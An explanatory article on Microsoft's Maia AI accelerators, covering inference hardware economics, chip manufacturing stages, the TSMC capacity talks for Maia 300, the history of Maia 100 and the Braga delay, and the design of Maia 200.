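# Microsoft's talks with TSMC over capacity for more than 300,000 Maia AI chips

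## How a cloud company gets an AI chip made

Microsoft designs the Maia line of AI chips for its own data centres, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them. On 10 August 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft was in talks with TSMC to secure capacity for more than 300,000 of the next model, the Maia 300, for delivery in 2027. Microsoft unveiled the chip on 12 October, and Reuters reported a plan to deploy possibly more than a million in 2027. These numbers matter mainly because Microsoft, like other cloud companies, buys large quantities of AI chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market.

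### What an accelerator does

An AI accelerator is a chip that quickly does the arithmetic AI models need, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most widely used. Microsoft's Maia, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are custom chips, which are accelerators that a cloud company designs for its own data centres.

Training produces a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and takes weeks. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests, often while a person waits. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) argues that inference cost decides whether AI is economically viable, and that current GPUs and TPUs do one half of inference inefficiently.

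A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the accelerator processes all the tokens of the prompt together. It uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens, so the speed of this phase is usually limited by arithmetic. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The accelerator must read the weights from memory again for every new token, and much of its arithmetic hardware sits idle while it does.

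According to Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, an accelerator's speed cannot exceed the smaller of P, its peak rate of calculation, and B × I, where B is the memory bandwidth (bytes fetched per second) and I is the number of calculations per byte fetched. Prefill has a high I and is limited by P, while decode has a low I and is limited by memory bandwidth. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that the Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times as much data per calculation in decode as in prefill.

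Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, occupies 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. An accelerator with eight of the newest memory stacks in Ma and Patterson's table could read about 16,400 gigabytes per second, so one pass through the weights would take 8.5 milliseconds. A single user would therefore get at most about 117 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is. Storing each weight in 8 bits (FP8) or 4 bits (FP4) halves or quarters the data and raises the limit to about 235 or 470 tokens per second, but the weights become less precise. Patel and Singh note that crude rounding to 8-bit integers sharply degrades models above about 6.7 billion weights, because a few values are around a hundred times larger than the rest. Engineers have found ways to treat those values separately.

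Cloud companies also process many users' requests in a batch, so that reading the weights once is enough for all of them. The benefit is limited because each conversation has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which the accelerator rereads for every token. For Llama 3 70B, the cache grows from 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens to 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000. The division between the phases also has exceptions. According to *SPAD* (2025), decode shifts towards the arithmetic limit in large batches, and prefill towards the memory limit when prompts are very short or very long.

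High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, is therefore important. A stack of the HBM3e generation delivers up to about 1,250 gigabytes per second, and a stack of its successor, HBM4, about 2,050. Even so, Ma and Patterson calculate that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's GPUs rose only 17-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their speed at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold. The largest models also don't fit in the memory of any single accelerator, so operators split them across many accelerators joined by a scale-up network of fast links. During decode, the chips constantly exchange small messages, so delay on those links matters more than bandwidth.

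### From design to data centre

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the making of a chip into thirteen stages. In the first, planners decide what work the chip will do, how much power it may draw and which process node it will use. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology; the Maia 200 uses TSMC's N3P, a 3-nanometre variant, and the Maia 300 uses N2P, a 2-nanometre one. The choice is hard to undo because engineers assemble the layout from a library of small circuits specific to one manufacturer's process, so moving to another manufacturer means redoing much of the work.

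The engineers then write the design as code and test it in simulation. Testing can take up to 70% of the total effort. In most modern chips, only 20–30% of the code is original. The rest is ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers, licensed from other firms. Meanwhile, the software team writes drivers on machines that imitate the unfinished chip.

Cloud companies seldom develop AI chips alone. Broadcom and Marvell hold roughly 95% of the market for co-designing custom AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play* (2026), and Marvell has worked with Amazon on Trainium and with Microsoft on Maia. OpenAI's recent Jalapeño chip shows the usual division of labour. OpenAI designed the chip around its own models, Broadcom turned the design into something a factory could make and supplied networking technology, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica worked on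 the boards and racks (OpenAI, 2026).

Design ends with tape-out, when the customer sends the finished layout to the manufacturer. Estimates of the time to tape-out depend on the starting point. Tom's Hardware gives one and a half to two years for a custom chip designed from scratch, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from the first concept. Jalapeño was faster. OpenAI announced that it took nine months, while Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months because they start from the hiring of the team in mid-2024.

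TSMC then makes the chips in thousands of steps on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across that each carry many chips. Engineers test chips from the first wafers on special boards to look for faults, and the first version rarely goes into production. A corrected version may need a new set of masks, the stencils used to print the circuit, which cost tens of millions of dollars.

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in their own factories, and customers must secure it separately from TSMC's wafers. Advanced packaging then joins the processor chips and HBM in one unit. TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is CoWoS. Many designers now also divide the processor into chiplets, small chips that the package joins so that they act as one; AMD's MI455X accelerator has 12. Customers have a little more choice in packaging than in wafers. *The Great AI Silicon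 Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) cites subcontractors such as ASE and Amkor, and a rival method from Intel that Google and Amazon have begun to adopt.

Finished units are tested under heat and load, then built into boards, servers and racks. The racks may need to be custom-designed. In 2023, Microsoft found that no existing rack suited the boards for its first Maia chip, so it built a wider one, with a cooling unit alongside that circulates liquid much as a car radiator does. The last requirement is a building with an electricity supply. In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia called the expansion of land, power and buildings "a complex, multi-year process".

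| Step | Who does it | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design, up to tape-out | Cloud company and design partner | 1.5 to 3 years | Tom's Hardware; HotHardware |
| First test wafers | TSMC | 3 to 4 months | Wong and colleagues |
| Tests and corrections | Cloud company and design partner | Months for each new version | Wong and colleagues |
| Production wafers | TSMC | 3 to 4 months | Wong and colleagues |
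| HBM, packaging, final tests, racks | Memory makers, TSMC or subcontractors, server builders | With the wafer and test steps above, a little over a year in OpenAI's plan | OpenAI; Shan and colleagues |
| Land, power and buildings | Cloud company or landlord | Several years, in parallel | Nvidia |

The figure for OpenAI is inferred from two dates. SemiAnalysis puts the chip's tape-out in late 2025, and OpenAI planned to first deploy it at the end of 2026. The figure applies to a small first batch from a company in a hurry. Large volumes take longer and depend on getting a place in the suppliers' schedules.

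### What it means to secure capacity

Capacity is the share of a manufacturer's wafer and packaging output that a customer has secured for a period. Customers start by forecasting their needs. Wong and colleagues advise chip designers to tell suppliers during planning how much wafer supply, memory and packaging they expect to need. According to Longport's account of TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, chief executive C. C. Wei said the company works with customers at least two to three years ahead. He added that many cloud companies were now asking TSMC for capacity directly, even though its immediate customer may be a chip designer.

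They do so because TSMC cannot expand quickly. A new factory takes two to three years to build and another two to three to reach full production, Wei said on a later call covered in TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. In the meantime TSMC has to divide a fixed output among its customers, so one can get more wafers soon only if another gives some up. That output will reportedly be about 180,000 3-nanometre wafers a month by late 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). Chiam and colleagues write that TSMC puts AI customers ahead of makers of phones and PCs because AI chips are larger, need more complex packaging and sell for more, and because the big AI companies have committed themselves years ahead.

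Buyers can strengthen their claim on supply by committing money to it. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion three months later. They reached $279 billion by July 2026 and $390 billion by October, almost eight times the figure a year before, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The July total covered several years of supply, mainly memory and manufacturing. Some buyers also pay in advance. Nvidia's accounts for October 2025, quoted in the online collection *Wiki/Primary documents*, list prepaid supply and capacity agreements.

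News reports often treat as one five stages with very different levels of commitment. Talks bind neither side. A reservation sets output aside for a customer, who can sometimes still withdraw. Nvidia, for example, says it may in certain instances cancel, reschedule or adjust its supply agreements before it places firm orders, possibly at a cost. An order obliges the customer to buy. When the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchases it had already promised to make.

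Delivery means that finished accelerators have reached the customer, which happens months after the wafers enter the factory. Deployment means that they are running in a data centre. Deployment can come long after delivery because the chips need a building and a power connection, and Nvidia warns its investors that customers who lack these may postpone purchases. Saying that 300,000 chips are under discussion is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that 300,000 have been delivered, and even after delivery the owner may not be able to run them all.

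Power is also why companies measure deployments in megawatts and gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). Ma and Patterson observe that power, space and carbon budgets often limit what a data centre can hold. If, for illustration, each accelerator and its share of the servers, network and cooling drew 2 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt site could run 50,000 accelerators. Chips that drew more power would lower the count but not necessarily the site's computing output, so the number of chips alone is a poor way to compare deployments that use chips from different generations or makers. Megawatt figures can also be ambiguous, because some cover only the computing equipment and others the whole site. Nvidia's guarantees for an Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease, for instance, refer to about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, in nine phases.

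### Nvidia's lead and the case for custom chips

GPUs account for roughly 80% of revenue from AI accelerators, and Patel and Singh cite a projection that Nvidia will hold 70–75% of the market through the decade. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, brought in $20 billion that quarter, its first on the market.

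Speed partly explains Nvidia's lead. The company reported in August that its previous generation, Blackwell, led every category of MLPerf Training 6.0, an industry benchmark. Software matters at least as much, because developers have built on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and its libraries for years. A GPU can run almost any model, whereas the owner of a custom chip must supply equivalent tools and adapt its models to them. Nvidia also sells the NVLink connections that make the 72 GPUs in a rack work together, and said in February 2026 that, by its own figures, the combination had cut the cost per token tenfold. Rivals can still challenge that lead. Shan and colleagues tested Jalapeño and judged it industry-leading, although they consider most first-generation chips uncompetitive.

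The companies that design alternatives to Nvidia's chips are among its best customers. The group Nvidia calls hyperscale, which includes the largest cloud companies, provided $60.1 billion of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that AI companies want more computing capacity, lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia. Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8% makes the cost motive plain. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2026 that supply would stay constrained "at least through the end of fiscal year '28", which ends in January 2028, SiliconANGLE reported. A cloud company also knows its own workload. Patel and Singh conclude that custom chips do best on stable work in very large volumes, which a popular chatbot or coding assistant can provide, while GPUs remain the flexible choice and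 the mainstay of training.

A cloud company that designs its own accelerator no longer pays Nvidia's margin on it, but still has to compete with Nvidia for wafers and memory. TSMC makes the chips of all five of the biggest cloud companies, and in 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium3 all used its 3-nanometre lines. These chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the same three manufacturers.

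## 2019 to 2025: Microsoft's first chip and the delay of its second

### The Athena project

Microsoft had designed chips for years before it built an AI accelerator. Patel and Xie (2023), in *Microsoft Infrastructure*, mention a processor called E2, for which the company adapted Windows, and security chips in every server it installs. The closest forerunner of Maia was Project Catapult, which used FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture) to speed up web search, AI and networking. Microsoft also worked with Intel on a custom FPGA, mainly for Bing, but dropped it because of problems on Intel's side. In 2023 Bing still relied heavily on FPGAs, while Google used mainly its own TPUs to speed up search.

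Microsoft says it bought most of its data-centre equipment off the shelf until 2016. It then began to design its own servers and racks, and over time chips became the main part it did not yet design. It secretly started work on an AI accelerator in 2019 or earlier. On 18 April 2023 The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Microsoft was developing a chip code-named Athena. Staff at Microsoft and OpenAI were already testing it on language models such as GPT-4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft reportedly developing its own AI chip named ‘Athena’* (2023). About 300 people reportedly worked on the project. AI Business' *Microsoft is Making its Own AI Chips, Called Athena* named TSMC as the manufacturer. Nvidia's GPUs were expensive, and so scarce that Microsoft rationed them among some of its teams, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft is developing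 an Athena AI chip for large language models*.

Accounts differ on the chip's original purpose. The 2023 reports describe a chip for training large language models. Two years later, The Information reported that Microsoft had originally designed it for image processing, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia's Blackwell*. These accounts could both be true, since the project ran for four years and the field changed during that time. *Inside Maia 100*, by two of the chip's engineers, Xu and Ramakrishnan (2024), includes a diagram showing an image decoder in the finished chip. This only weakly supports the later account, since a decoder is also useful for chatbots that accept pictures.

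### Maia 100 in figures

Microsoft unveiled Athena as Maia 100 on 15 November 2023. Patel and Xie count Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as the four big US cloud companies, and Microsoft was the last of them to show an AI chip. It planned to start installing the chip early in 2024, first for its Copilot assistants and the Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers of its Azure cloud use OpenAI's models. Microsoft intended the chip for both training and inference. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped refine the chip and had tested it with its models.

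Most of the figures below come from slides that Xu and Ramakrishnan presented at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, in 2024. The transistor count comes from Microsoft, and the number of memory stacks comes from Lockwood's *Maia 100*.

| Feature | Maia 100 |
|---|---|
| Manufacture | TSMC 5-nanometre process node, CoWoS packaging |
| Size | About 820 mm², 105 billion transistors |
| Memory | 64 gigabytes of HBM2E in four stacks |
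| Memory bandwidth | 1,800 gigabytes per second |
| Memory on the processor itself | About 500 megabytes |
| Peak speed, in quadrillions of operations per second | 3 at 6 bits, 1.5 at 9 bits, 0.8 at 16 bits |
| Power | Up to 700 watts by design, 500 watts as installed |
| Network | 12 Ethernet ports of 400 gigabits per second each |

The unusual 6-bit and 9-bit number formats belong to a family called microscaling, or MX, in which a small block of numbers shares a scaling factor. This saves memory and loses less precision than crude rounding would. Microsoft called Maia 100 the first implementation of MX and presented the format as an industry standard, whose specification it had released with AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200 Inference Accelerator* nevertheless describes the chip's own versions, MX6 and MX9, as proprietary. Microsoft replaced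 them with FP4 and FP8 in its second chip, which made it easier to bring in models from other hardware.

Maia 100's scale-up network uses Ethernet, the standard networking technology in data centres, with a custom protocol on top. The same network connects the chips to the wider cluster. Each server holds four chips. According to Lockwood, each chip has twelve ports and uses three for each of its three neighbours in the server and the remaining three for switches. A chip can therefore exchange 3.6 terabits per second with its neighbours but only 1.2 with all the other chips. NAND Research puts the largest group of linked chips at 2,304.

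Microsoft placed a liquid-cooling unit beside each rack because the buildings it already owned had no provision for large liquid chillers. It can also apply what it learned from the rack to other companies' chips.

Software was harder to replace because developers had spent years using Nvidia's CUDA. Xu and Ramakrishnan showed that a model written in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, could be moved to Maia by changing one line. Reaching top speed took more work. The routine for attention, a central step in language models, needed hundreds of lines in Triton, a portable language from OpenAI, and thousands in Maia's own programming interface.

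### A poor fit for language models

*Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) argues that Microsoft settled Maia 100's architecture before the boom in generative AI and so gave the chip too little memory bandwidth for inference. Calculations for a model with 70 billion weights, such as Llama 3 70B, support this. At 8 bits per weight, the model would need 70 gigabytes, more than one Maia 100 can hold. At 6 bits, it would take up 52.5 gigabytes. Generating each token would require reading all the weights once, which would take about 29 milliseconds and limit a single user to roughly 34 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token, about 140 billion operations, would take only 0.05 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed.

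The chip would thus need a batch of about 600 users to keep its arithmetic units busy, but it would have only 11.5 gigabytes left for their key-value caches. A conversation of about 4,000 tokens needs 1.3 gigabytes, so there would be room for only eight users. Spreading the model over a server's four chips would make room for about 150, still far too few, and longer conversations would lower that number.

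The 500 megabytes of memory on the processor are too small to solve this problem. They could hold an entire image-recognition model of the kind common in 2019, but less than 1% of this language model. Xu and Ramakrishnan describe using that memory for intermediate results, which avoids some accesses to the HBM.

ServeTheHome's *Microsoft MAIA 100 AI Accelerator for Azure* (2024) notes that using the older HBM2E spared Microsoft from competing with Nvidia and AMD for the newest memory. Microsoft accepted that competition with its second chip, which NAND Research calculates has 3.4 times the memory and 3.9 times the bandwidth of the first.

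### How much Microsoft used Maia 100

Sources conflict on whether Microsoft moved GPT-3.5 to Maia 100 in 2023 or only tested the chip with it. In November 2023 Microsoft was testing the chip with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Azure Maia AI chip and Cobalt CPU planned for 2024*. Rani Borkar, who ran Microsoft's data-centre hardware division, told CNBC that the company was also testing it with Bing's chatbot and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, CryptoSlate reported. But according to an October 2025 article from The Register, reposted on SemiWiki, Microsoft moved GPT-3.5 to Maia 100 in 2023, which freed up GPUs.

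In June 2025, however, The Information's sources said that Microsoft was still only testing Maia 100 internally and that neither ChatGPT nor Copilot ran on it, according to The Decoder's summary. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also write that Microsoft did not make the chip in high volume or use it in production.

The Register's date is doubtful because in November 2023 Microsoft was still planning to install the first chips the following year. Microsoft may still have put the chip to some live use, since ServeTheHome reported from Hot Chips that the company ran each one at 500 watts "in production". A small trial with some real traffic would fit most of these accounts. Microsoft's announcements give no production figures, and NAND Research notes that cloud customers never got general access to the chip.

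Maia 100 therefore did little to replace GPUs, but Microsoft built on much of it for the second chip, Maia 200. Xu and Ramakrishnan write that the first generation's aims included building up the software and introducing liquid cooling. Maia 200 uses a further developed version of the same Ethernet network and a second version of the cooling unit.

### The Braga delay

Microsoft was already designing a second generation when it presented its first chip. On 27 June 2025, Wayne Ma and Qianer Liu reported in The Information that the new chip, code-named Braga, was delayed, citing three unnamed people involved in the work. Microsoft had hoped to have Braga in its data centres in 2025, but mass production had slipped by at least six months, to 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025). The sources also expected Braga to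 fall well short of Blackwell, the GPU generation Nvidia released in late 2024. Microsoft did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

The report attributed the delay to unexpected design changes, a shortage of staff and high turnover. According to The Decoder's summary, Microsoft added features during development that OpenAI had asked for, and the design then became unstable in simulations. Managers nevertheless kept to the original deadline for freezing the design, the pressure grew, and a wave of employees resigned. Late additions create extra work in any chip project, because engineers have to retest every part that a new feature affects. Ma and Liu also wrote that AI was developing so fast that specialised chips struggled to keep up with Nvidia's more general ones.

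Microsoft cancelled a separate training chip in early 2024, which left three inference chips: Braga for 2025, Braga-R for 2026 and Clea, also known as Maia 300, for 2027. The Information's sources did not expect Microsoft to compete with Nvidia on performance per watt until Clea at the earliest.

In a second report, on 2 July, two people with direct knowledge told The Information that Microsoft would release less ambitious designs through 2028 to avoid further delays. Zafar reports in *Microsoft's In-House AI Chip Delayed As Firm Worried About Losing To NVIDIA* that Microsoft planned an intermediate chip for 2027, probably called Maia 280, that would link two Braga chips. Executives believed it could outperform Nvidia's 2027 chips by up to 30%, apparently per watt, and they eventually wanted to make hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

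Braga was indeed delayed, and it became Maia 200. The first units were on their way to data centres in Iowa in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026). Microsoft did not follow the revised roadmap as reported. Maia 300, the chip it unveiled for 2027, uses a newer process node than Maia 200, so it cannot simply be two Braga chips joined together. The 300,000 chips under discussion in August 2026 were in line with Microsoft's old ambition, and the later figure of a million was well above it.

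### GPUs and OpenAI's designs

While its own chips lagged, Microsoft kept buying other companies' chips in very large numbers. Nvidia employees told The Information that Microsoft was their largest customer by revenue in 2024. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that each of the GPU buildings in Microsoft's new Fairwater data centres uses about 300 megawatts and has space for more than 150,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Microsoft also bought AMD GPUs, which it had announced for Azure on the same day as Maia 100, and rented capacity from smaller cloud companies such as Nebius and Lambda.

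Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in early October 2025 that Nvidia had so far offered the best performance for the price. When an interviewer asked whether Microsoft wanted its data centres to use mainly its own chips in the longer term, he answered "Yeah, absolutely", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft's CTO Hopes to Swap Most AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*.

A month later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, chief executive Satya Nadella explained why Microsoft was ordering so few Maia chips. He compares accelerators by their total cost across the fleet, and by that measure even Nvidia's previous generation is hard for a new chip to beat. All models run on Nvidia's GPUs, which customers ask for. A company with its own accelerator needs its own models to run on it, or it has to create or subsidise the demand. Nadella therefore wanted to develop Maia together with MAI, Microsoft's family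 of models.

This argument was convenient for a company whose chip was late, but it is also economically sound, since an unused accelerator saves no money. Microsoft had done something similar with ordinary processors, adding AMD's chips to Intel's and then its own Cobalt. Days after Maia 200 launched, Nadella said that Microsoft would keep buying GPUs from Nvidia and AMD (Bort, 2026, *Microsoft won’t stop buying AI chips from Nvidia, AMD*).

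In the same podcast, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis asked what level of access Microsoft had to OpenAI's chip programme, and Nadella replied, "All of it." The only exception was OpenAI's consumer hardware. After years of building supercomputers with OpenAI, Microsoft had given it some intellectual property to help it start. Microsoft now planned to build OpenAI's systems for OpenAI first and then use them more widely. According to *Microsoft will use OpenAI custom chip effort to inform its own* (Nusca, 2025), Microsoft's rights come from the companies' reworked agreement, which covers OpenAI's research until 2030 and its models until 2032. Nadella did not give an end date for the chip designs.

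Access to OpenAI's chip design gave Microsoft a fallback if its own chip effort failed again. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought that OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, was developing much better than Maia and that Microsoft might end up using it to run OpenAI's models. Microsoft would still have to secure wafers, packaging and HBM for every chip it made from the design. Jalapeño was also due too late to help with the Braga delay. OpenAI planned to deploy it only from the end of 2026, and by then Microsoft had put Maia 200 into service and unveiled Maia 300.

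### Reports about Broadcom and Intel

Reports of two other possible changes, to Microsoft's design partner and to its manufacturer, rest on anonymous sources. On 5 December 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft was discussing future custom chips with Broadcom, which would replace Marvell. Longport's *Also want to shake off NVIDIA* attributes this to one source involved in the discussions, while Techstrong IT's *Microsoft in talks to switch custom chip partner from Marvell to Broadcom* cites several. Techstrong IT adds that Microsoft seemed to want higher performance and a more complete service, and that Broadcom had recently announced its work on OpenAI's chip. Sharing a design partner with OpenAI might make it easier for Microsoft to use OpenAI's designs, although neither outlet gives that as a reason for the talks.

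A switch would have come too late to affect Maia 300, because a custom chip usually takes at least a year and a half to reach tape-out and Microsoft unveiled Maia 300 ten months after the report. Tom's Hardware still listed Marvell as a partner on Maia in its 2026 survey of the custom-chip market.

In early 2024 Intel and Microsoft announced that Intel would make a custom processor for Microsoft on 18A, a forthcoming Intel manufacturing process, but they did not reveal what the processor was for. On 17 October 2025 Demerjian (2025) reported on SemiAccurate that Intel's contract-manufacturing business had a large AI customer for 18A or its variant 18A-P. Other outlets identified the customer as Microsoft but disagreed about the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Foundry secures contract to build Microsoft's Maia 2 next-gen AI processor* described it as the second Maia, while Maruccia, in *Intel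 has secured Microsoft as a major foundry client*, wrote that it was the third, code-named Griffin.

A second manufacturer would have given Microsoft a source of wafers outside TSMC, where it competes with Nvidia for capacity, but switching would have meant redoing much of the chip's layout. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that TSMC was producing Maia 200, and Maia 300 uses TSMC's N2P process. Any order Intel may have for a Maia chip must therefore be for another model or version.

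## January to August 2026: Maia 200 enters service in small numbers

Microsoft launched Maia 200, once code-named Braga, on 26 January 2026. It designed the chip for inference alone, though it had meant the earlier Maia 100 to handle both training and inference. Microsoft's launch announcement, *Maia 200*, called it the most efficient inference system the company had ever deployed. Seven months later, Microsoft had reportedly made only tens of thousands of the chips, and it had named just two data-centre regions that used them.

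### The design compared with Maia 100

*Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, by Microsoft executives Dighe and Levin (2026), describes the chip in more detail than the announcement does. Microsoft says only that the chip uses a 3-nanometre process, and NAND Research identifies the variant as N3P.

| Feature | Maia 100 | Maia 200 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC process node | 5-nanometre | N3P (3-nanometre) |
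| Transistors | 105 billion | Over 140 billion |
| High-bandwidth memory | 64 gigabytes of HBM2E | 216 gigabytes of HBM3e |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 terabytes per second | 7 terabytes per second |
| Memory on the processor itself | About 500 megabytes | 272 megabytes |
| Peak speed, in petaFLOPS (quadrillions of operations per second) | 3 at 6 bits, 1.5 at 9 bits | 10.1 in FP4, 5.1 in FP8 |
| Power by design | 700 watts | 750 watts |
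| Network bandwidth in each direction | 0.6 terabytes per second | 1.4 terabytes per second |
| Largest group of linked chips | 2,304 | 6,144 |

The processor measures 820 mm², about the same as its predecessor, so the finer process node accounts for the extra transistors. NAND Research notes that current printing equipment cannot make a single chip larger than 858 mm². A chip this big is likely to have a faulty part, so Microsoft included spare computing units and spare memory. NAND Research estimates that 88 of 96 cores are usable in a typical chip.

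The extra memory corrects Maia 100's main weakness. Llama 3 70B takes up 35 gigabytes in FP4. Maia 200 can read that in 5 milliseconds, so a single user can get at most 200 tokens per second, compared with about 34 on Maia 100 at 6 bits. The remaining 181 gigabytes can hold the key-value caches of about 140 conversations of 4,000 tokens, up from eight on Maia 100.

Microsoft's announcement also says that Maia 200 can "effortlessly run today's largest models". That can only be true of several chips working together. One chip holds at most 432 billion weights in FP4, which would leave no space for caches. A model with a trillion weights would need 500 gigabytes, which would fit in a server with four of the chips.

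The chip is fastest at low precision, running twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8 and eight times as fast as in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Dighe and Levin write that models can keep robust accuracy in FP4. NAND Research cautions that teams whose models need 16 bits may find the chip too slow and have to use more expensive GPUs.

### How data moves through the chip

Much of Maia 200's design concerns moving weights from HBM to the arithmetic units, a transfer repeated for every token during decode. The chip's basic unit is the tile, which contains an engine for multiplying tables of numbers, a more flexible engine for other calculations, a control processor and a small memory. Several tiles form a cluster and share a larger memory. The tile and cluster memories together make up the chip's 272 megabytes of SRAM, which is faster than HBM but takes up much more space per bit.

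According to Dighe and Levin, a block of weights takes roughly this route:

1. A copying circuit, called a DMA engine, fetches the block from HBM into a cluster's memory. If several clusters need the same block, the chip reads it once and sends each of them a copy.
2. Another DMA engine copies the part that a tile needs into the tile's own memory.
3. A converter expands the compressed numbers into the format used for the calculation, fast enough not to hold up the flow.
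4. The multiplication engine combines the weights with the activations, the intermediate values for the text being processed. The weights can be in FP4 while the activations are in FP8, which preserves some precision.
5. The flexible engine carries out steps that need up to 32 bits. Where possible, intermediate results stay in the tile's memory, which saves a trip to HBM and back.
6. If the model is spread over several chips, a third kind of DMA engine sends partial results across the network.

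While a tile multiplies one block, the DMA engines fetch the next, and hardware signals mark when each block is ready. Short control messages travel on a separate part of the on-chip network, so they never wait behind large transfers.

Microsoft explained the principle behind this at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. The company calls it software-defined local access, according to ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The arithmetic units use only data in the memory next to them, and software plans all the transfers before the model runs. Many other processors have automatic caches, in which the hardware decides during the run which data to keep nearby. Planning ahead makes the timing predictable and reduces traffic on the chip, but it makes more work for programmers, who have to tune each kernel (a small program for one operation, such as attention)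 to the chip's layout.

Rooprai (2026) writes in *Anthropic in talks to use Microsoft's AI chips, The Information reports* that Microsoft gave Maia 200 a significant amount of SRAM, which can speed up chatbots that serve many users. But Maia 200 has little more than half as much SRAM as Maia 100, and NAND Research estimates that the SRAM's total bandwidth fell by about 60%. All of it could hold less than 1% of Llama 3 70B in FP4. Microsoft in effect traded on-chip memory for much more HBM, which suits large language models better.

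### The Ethernet network

Like its predecessor, Maia 200 is installed in servers of four directly linked chips. When chips split the work of computing a single layer of a model, they constantly exchange data, so Microsoft keeps this traffic inside the server, where it doesn't have to pass through a switch. Dighe and Levin argue that this saves time, power and cabling compared with sending all traffic through switches.

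Traffic to other servers passes through two tiers of Ethernet switches, one within each rack and one between racks. A full cluster has 1,536 servers in 128 racks, or 48 chips per rack and 6,144 in all. The chips alone would draw up to 4.6 megawatts. Many AI systems connect small groups of accelerators with one network and join the groups with another, but Maia 200 has no second network.

Microsoft again runs its own protocol over standard switches, which it can buy from several suppliers. The new version, the AI Transport Layer, spreads each transfer over many paths and steers around congestion. The network controller is part of the processor, so Microsoft doesn't need to buy separate network cards. But NAND Research points out that Microsoft can upgrade the controller only when it makes a new chip.

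Dighe and Levin say the network is not meant for large-scale training, which requires much more intensive data exchange among all the chips. Some inference also needs such exchanges. For example, many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts for each token, and those parts may sit on different chips. At Hot Chips, Microsoft showed almost 1.3 terabytes per second for an operation that adds up results from all the chips, but a peak of only 655 gigabytes per second when every chip sends different data to every other.

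Maia 200 is easier to install than its predecessor, for which Microsoft had to build a special wide rack. It uses the same rack and power standard as Azure's GPU systems and can go into buildings with either air or liquid cooling.

### Peak speed against Amazon and Google

At the launch, Microsoft called Maia 200 the most powerful chip designed in-house by any of the largest cloud companies. It claimed three times the FP4 performance of Amazon's Trainium3 and more FP8 performance than Google's seventh-generation TPU. ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator, claiming better performance per dollar* gives the TPU's FP8 figure as 4.61 petaFLOPS, which makes Maia 200's lead about 10%. Microsoft used a different number format for each comparison, and the claimed threefold lead over Trainium3 applies only to models that run in FP4.

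These peak figures assume that the arithmetic units are always busy, which they seldom are during decode. Suppose a server with four Maia 200s runs Llama 3 70B in FP4 for 360 users at once, each with a conversation of 4,000 tokens. At peak speed, the arithmetic for one new token per user would take about 1.25 milliseconds. Reading the weights would take equally long, but reading the users' key-value caches would take almost 17 milliseconds. The arithmetic units would therefore be busy about 7% of the time, and doubling their peak speed would hardly help. Models with more compact caches would keep the arithmetic units busier, as would prefill.

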